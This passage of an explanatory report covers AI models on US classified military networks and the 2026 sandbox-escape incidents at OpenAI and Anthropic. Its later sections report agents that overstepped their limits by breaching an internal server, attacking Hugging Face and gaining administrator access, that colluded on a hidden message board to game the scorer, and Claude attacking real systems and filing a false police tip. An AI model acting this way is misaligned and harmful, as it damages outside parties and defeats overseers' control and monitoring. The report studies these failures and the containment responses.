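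A former defense official described the preparation to Nextgov as "arduous". Staff had to find enough computing power, track users and their security conditions, and satisfy both DISA and the National Security Agency. Most of this work would be necessary even without an air gap.

What a delay means for users also depends on how often developers release new models:

share of time spent behind = delay ÷ time between releases

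If a developer releases a new version every 13 weeks and each takes five weeks to reach a classified network, users there are one version behind about 38% of the time. If the delay is longer than the gap between releases, users are always behind. With GPT-4's delay of nearly 14 months and the same release schedule, they would usually be four or five versions behind.

Later models may also not have arrived as quickly as the January delivery. If Microsoft's August product guide was complete, the company's classified clouds still lacked GPT-5.4 more than four months after Hegseth's target date.

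### Complaints about missing features

The most detailed complaint was about GenAI.mil. An unnamed official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no API, an interface that lets other programs use a model, and the official couldn't build agents or use the platform inside an email inbox.

The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, given without a description of the tasks. The remark about agents is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's statement in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them on the platform. The official may have meant agents that can act in other systems, such as email. Whether the missing features are available depends on what the Pentagon has built and which permissions it has granted. An air gap can't explain their absence, because GenAI.mil doesn't have one.

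Some early users also thought GenAI.mil was worse than the tools it was meant to replace. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* reported one official's view that two older systems, Ask Sage and the Army's CamoGPT, had "more security and applications". CamoGPT can't access the web but can handle classified information on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network. The official was apparently comparing the tools in general, not CamoGPT's performance on SIPRNet, but the comparison suggests that a connected product isn't always more useful.

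Public criticism of the classified systems is less specific. It mostly concerns old models, slow access to new ones and dependence on one supplier, not particular missing features. Kahn hoped the May agreements would give users of classified networks the choice of models that civilians and staff on unclassified networks already had.

Users may be dissatisfied, but a person who works on a classified network can't easily tell a reporter which task the model failed at, because the task may be secret. One limitation is the lack of live web search. An analyst who wants to check a secret report against this morning's news has to look up the news on another computer or wait for staff to import it.

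### Agents and tools on classified networks

Models on classified networks already work with other software. Claude drew on classified data through Palantir's Maven system, and Los Alamos has a chatbot that searches weapons records. In both cases, the other software finds the information and the model helps a person use it.

It is harder to establish whether agents, which choose their own next steps and act on other systems, also run there. The Pentagon wants them. Its January strategy includes an "Agent Network" project for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it). The suppliers also have products to offer. Since April 2026, Google has had a system for running agents entirely inside a customer's isolated network.

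There is less evidence of actual use. Kahn told Scientific American that Claude, before its removal, worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, sitting "on top" of existing software and appearing only in certain places. In March 2026 Michael said that Google's agents would start on unclassified networks, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). Talks about classified use were still under way.

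Microsoft also started with unclassified work. In January, it was still planning better support for agents on its classified clouds. *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026), which announced its agent service in September, does not mention those clouds.

Some agents may well be running on classified networks in trials or secret projects, but no company or official has publicly confirmed routine use. Michael chose to start with unclassified networks because they have the most users, not because agents would be dangerous on classified ones.

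Permissions may also cause delays. A chatbot that summarizes supply reports only needs to read them, but an agent that reorders spare parts must be able to change records in a logistics system. The official responsible for that system has to accept the risk that the agent will order the wrong parts. Neither connecting the agent to the internet nor isolating it further would remove this risk.

### Does the Pentagon want isolation?

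The Pentagon mostly seems to accept isolation because using AI with secret data requires it. Where the rules allow a connection, it has advertised web search as a benefit. Hegseth treated approvals as obstacles and wanted models on classified networks almost as soon as the public has them, which suggests that he did not value isolation for its own sake.

Besides secrecy, an air gap protects the Pentagon from a supplier remotely switching off a model. But Michael responded to dependence on a supplier by signing more suppliers, not by asking for more air-gapped copies, and OpenAI's agreement keeps its model in a cloud service.

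The Pentagon's staff and its leaders may also want different things. An intelligence officer whose sources could die if their names leaked would probably want strict isolation even if no rule required it. But the officer would want it to protect the names, and would have the same reason to isolate a spreadsheet that listed them.

### The four questions

The Pentagon's own security rules required the isolation in the May agreements. None of the eight suppliers had to demand it, since the contracts were for classified networks that already existed. The networks were isolated because their data was secret, and the comparison with GenAI.mil supports this. Google and OpenAI supply models to both classified and unclassified networks, but live web search is available only on the unclassified side. Products at the same impact level also differ in ways that complicate the comparison slightly, such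 as ChatGPT Mil's offline search, but these differences don't follow any known ranking of the models by danger.

The models are used more directly for combat on the classified networks than on GenAI.mil, which is almost the opposite of what a policy of containment would suggest. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want GenAI.mil's models used for combat, and the platform mainly supports paperwork, planning and logistics. On the classified networks, the agreements allow any lawful operational use, and Maven's models help staff choose targets.

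## Isolation because of the model itself: testing environments in 2026

AI developers isolate models because of what the models might do, but mainly during testing. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions on the real internet during tests, and both companies responded by tightening isolation. These cases are the strongest evidence that the model itself is still one reason for isolation.

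### Why developers test models in sandboxes

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how well it can break into computers. Testers give it hacking exercises, such as getting into a practice machine and retrieving hidden text. To measure the model's full ability, they usually turn off the classifiers that would block this work in the public version.

The exercise takes place in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The model writes a command, and the sandbox runs it and returns the result as text. The model's weights normally stay on other servers, so the sandbox limits what the model's commands can reach, whereas an air-gapped classified network also contains the weights.

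When a model is tested with the usual safeguards off, much of the protection depends on the sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that such testing is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". The models had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal server, which fetched them from outside. Because of that server, the environment was not strictly air-gapped.

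The agents found previously unknown flaws in the server and got online through it. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed most of the activity to a research model the company had never planned to release. Before the incident, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible.

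OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, an independent AI evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

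The investigators took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did that week, but not of whether OpenAI's account of its isolation or its repairs is accurate.

According to OpenAI, the isolation had failed weeks earlier. Agents in training reached the internet on 26 May, and one team noticed some of this activity around then. After an outage in early July, staff rebuilt the server, but the leaders handling the problem didn't know about the message board. The agents were online again by 8 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

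A true air gap would have blocked the route to Hugging Face, but it would not have prevented the breach inside OpenAI's own network, where agents gained full administrator access to a cluster of research computers between 13 and 19 July. That breach is more relevant to classified networks, because an agent there would already be on the same side of the air gap as the secret files.

### What OpenAI changed

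OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. It began building more isolated sandboxes and added network controls meant to keep a break-in at a single service from opening a path to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

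OpenAI's new monitoring rules depend on how capable the model is. They require automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the stronger Astra-class models, the requirement covers all research use with tools. None of the rules for classified networks described so far has such a threshold. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

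### Claude's tests, from cyber exercises to ordinary tasks

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of a total of three outside organizations. Testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open, so no model had to escape the environment to get online.

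In its reasoning, Claude at first treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from so few cases. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, and reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as severe.

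In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave the model more of the blame, citing Claude's willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It also mentioned a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty barrier can't explain that case.

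From 31 August, Anthropic's default for cyber tests, including those by outside partners, was a hardened sandbox with no internet access, where the only permitted connection was to the model itself. Anthropic also asked partners to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and to confirm that each task could be solved. It had found that agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible.

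On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed different cases, in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies, and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Sizov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that one action was a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

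The tasks were ordinary ones, such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data, according to a Korean-language summary by PyTorchKR (2026), a forum for AI developers. Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but it still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could be confident of monitoring and controlling its agents. This isolation was much broader than the August default, which had applied only to cyber tests.

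| Tests | Isolation at the time | What failed | New isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | No direct internet access, but an internal server could fetch software | Agents broke through the server | More isolated sandboxes and stricter network controls |
| Anthropic's cyber tests, January to July 2026 | Supposed to have no internet access | The connection was open by mistake | No internet access by default, checked before each test |
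| Anthropic's ordinary tasks, disclosed in October 2026 | Live web access, with some limits | Claude worked around limits or took actions it should not have | No live internet access in any internal evaluation |

### The public versions stayed online

Neither company took its public models off the internet. OpenAI said the July events did not affect how its products worked, and by October it was letting ChatGPT control tabs in users' own browsers. Anthropic's August rules did not apply to customers using models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5, and its October suspension covered internal evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that "neither is stopping", although both companies had slowed or paused some work.

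A model may therefore have less internet access in its developer's laboratory than in a customer's office. The companies justify this mainly by saying that public models have safeguards that the test versions lack. OpenAI has some evidence for this from an evaluation it created after the incident, in which the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found in July.

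This argument is reasonable for hacking tests, in which developers deliberately remove protections and ask the model to attack something. It is weaker for the October cases, because customers also ask Claude to search the web and fill in forms, and some of the unintended actions happened while Anthropic's own staff were using Claude for their work. Anthropic relies on several layers of defence in real use, including training and classifiers. But according to Sizov, the company acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

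The difference may arise partly because an evaluation can do without the live web more easily than a customer can. Anthropic can run an evaluation on stored or simulated pages, although this makes it less realistic. A customer who uses Claude to book a flight needs the real website.

### Government testing and classified systems

By early August, the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, as Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", while large technology companies proposed ideas that would preserve their federal contracts. Because the measures are secret, it is unclear whether they require models to be isolated.

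Later that month, the NSA took a key role in a new government programme for testing models, which companies join voluntarily. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It is also unclear whether the NSA runs these tests on classified systems, though it would have good reason to if it wanted to see whether a model could find software flaws that the agency knows about but hasn't disclosed.

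At least one earlier government test, the Top Secret evaluation that Anthropic and the Energy Department ran in 2024, took place on a classified system. The department is responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, and the most sensitive question it can ask about a model is whether the model would help someone build a nuclear weapon.

An expert judging the answers has to know which are correct, and the correct ones may be Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information. Even the questions could reveal which design details matter most. A model's list of ten possible solutions to a design problem might be harmless on its own but become a useful guide for a weapons programme once the expert marks the correct one.

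Officials run such a test because of what the model might be able to do, but they need a classified system because of the test material. The same questions would need the same protection if experts put them to a weak model. Officials could test even a strong model on an ordinary network if the test used only published physics, unless they also worried about what the model might do during the test.

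### Rules for classified networks

OpenAI's August account and Anthropic's list of changes from the same month don't mention classified networks. The measures they describe apply to the companies' own research systems and to partners who test their models. It is unclear whether the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies changed their rules in response to the incidents, and they might keep such a change secret.

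The Pentagon kept adopting OpenAI's models. ChatGPT Mil opened for unclassified work five days after OpenAI published its full account of the incident. A secret rule could still have added monitoring or limited what agents may do.

Such a rule would be more useful than a second air gap. The July agents did much of their damage by moving between internal systems and sharing what they found. On a classified network, separate permissions for each agent and live monitoring by cleared staff would directly address both behaviors.

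### The four questions

The developers required these test environments to be isolated, and Anthropic asked its outside testers to follow the same practices. No secrecy law or government customer was involved. The developers' stated reason was containment, since a model that could reach real systems might attack them or take other harmful actions.

The tests contained little secret data to protect, which supports the explanation that they were isolated because of the model itself. ExploitGym's paper and code were already online, and the organizations in Anthropic's cyber exercises were supposed to be fictional. OpenAI also tied its monitoring rules to a model's capabilities. It tightened control over model weights at the same time, which also helps prevent theft, but preventing theft would not require testers to keep Claude from submitting forms on public websites.

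The developers isolate a capable model most strictly when they have removed its safeguards or don't yet trust their ability to monitor it. Capability alone doesn't determine whether a model gets internet access, since GPT-5.6 Sol was both a subject of the July tests and a public product.

Inside the sandbox, a model may do things its public version would refuse to do, including attacking the practice machines. Testers can give it that freedom because the sandbox is isolated.
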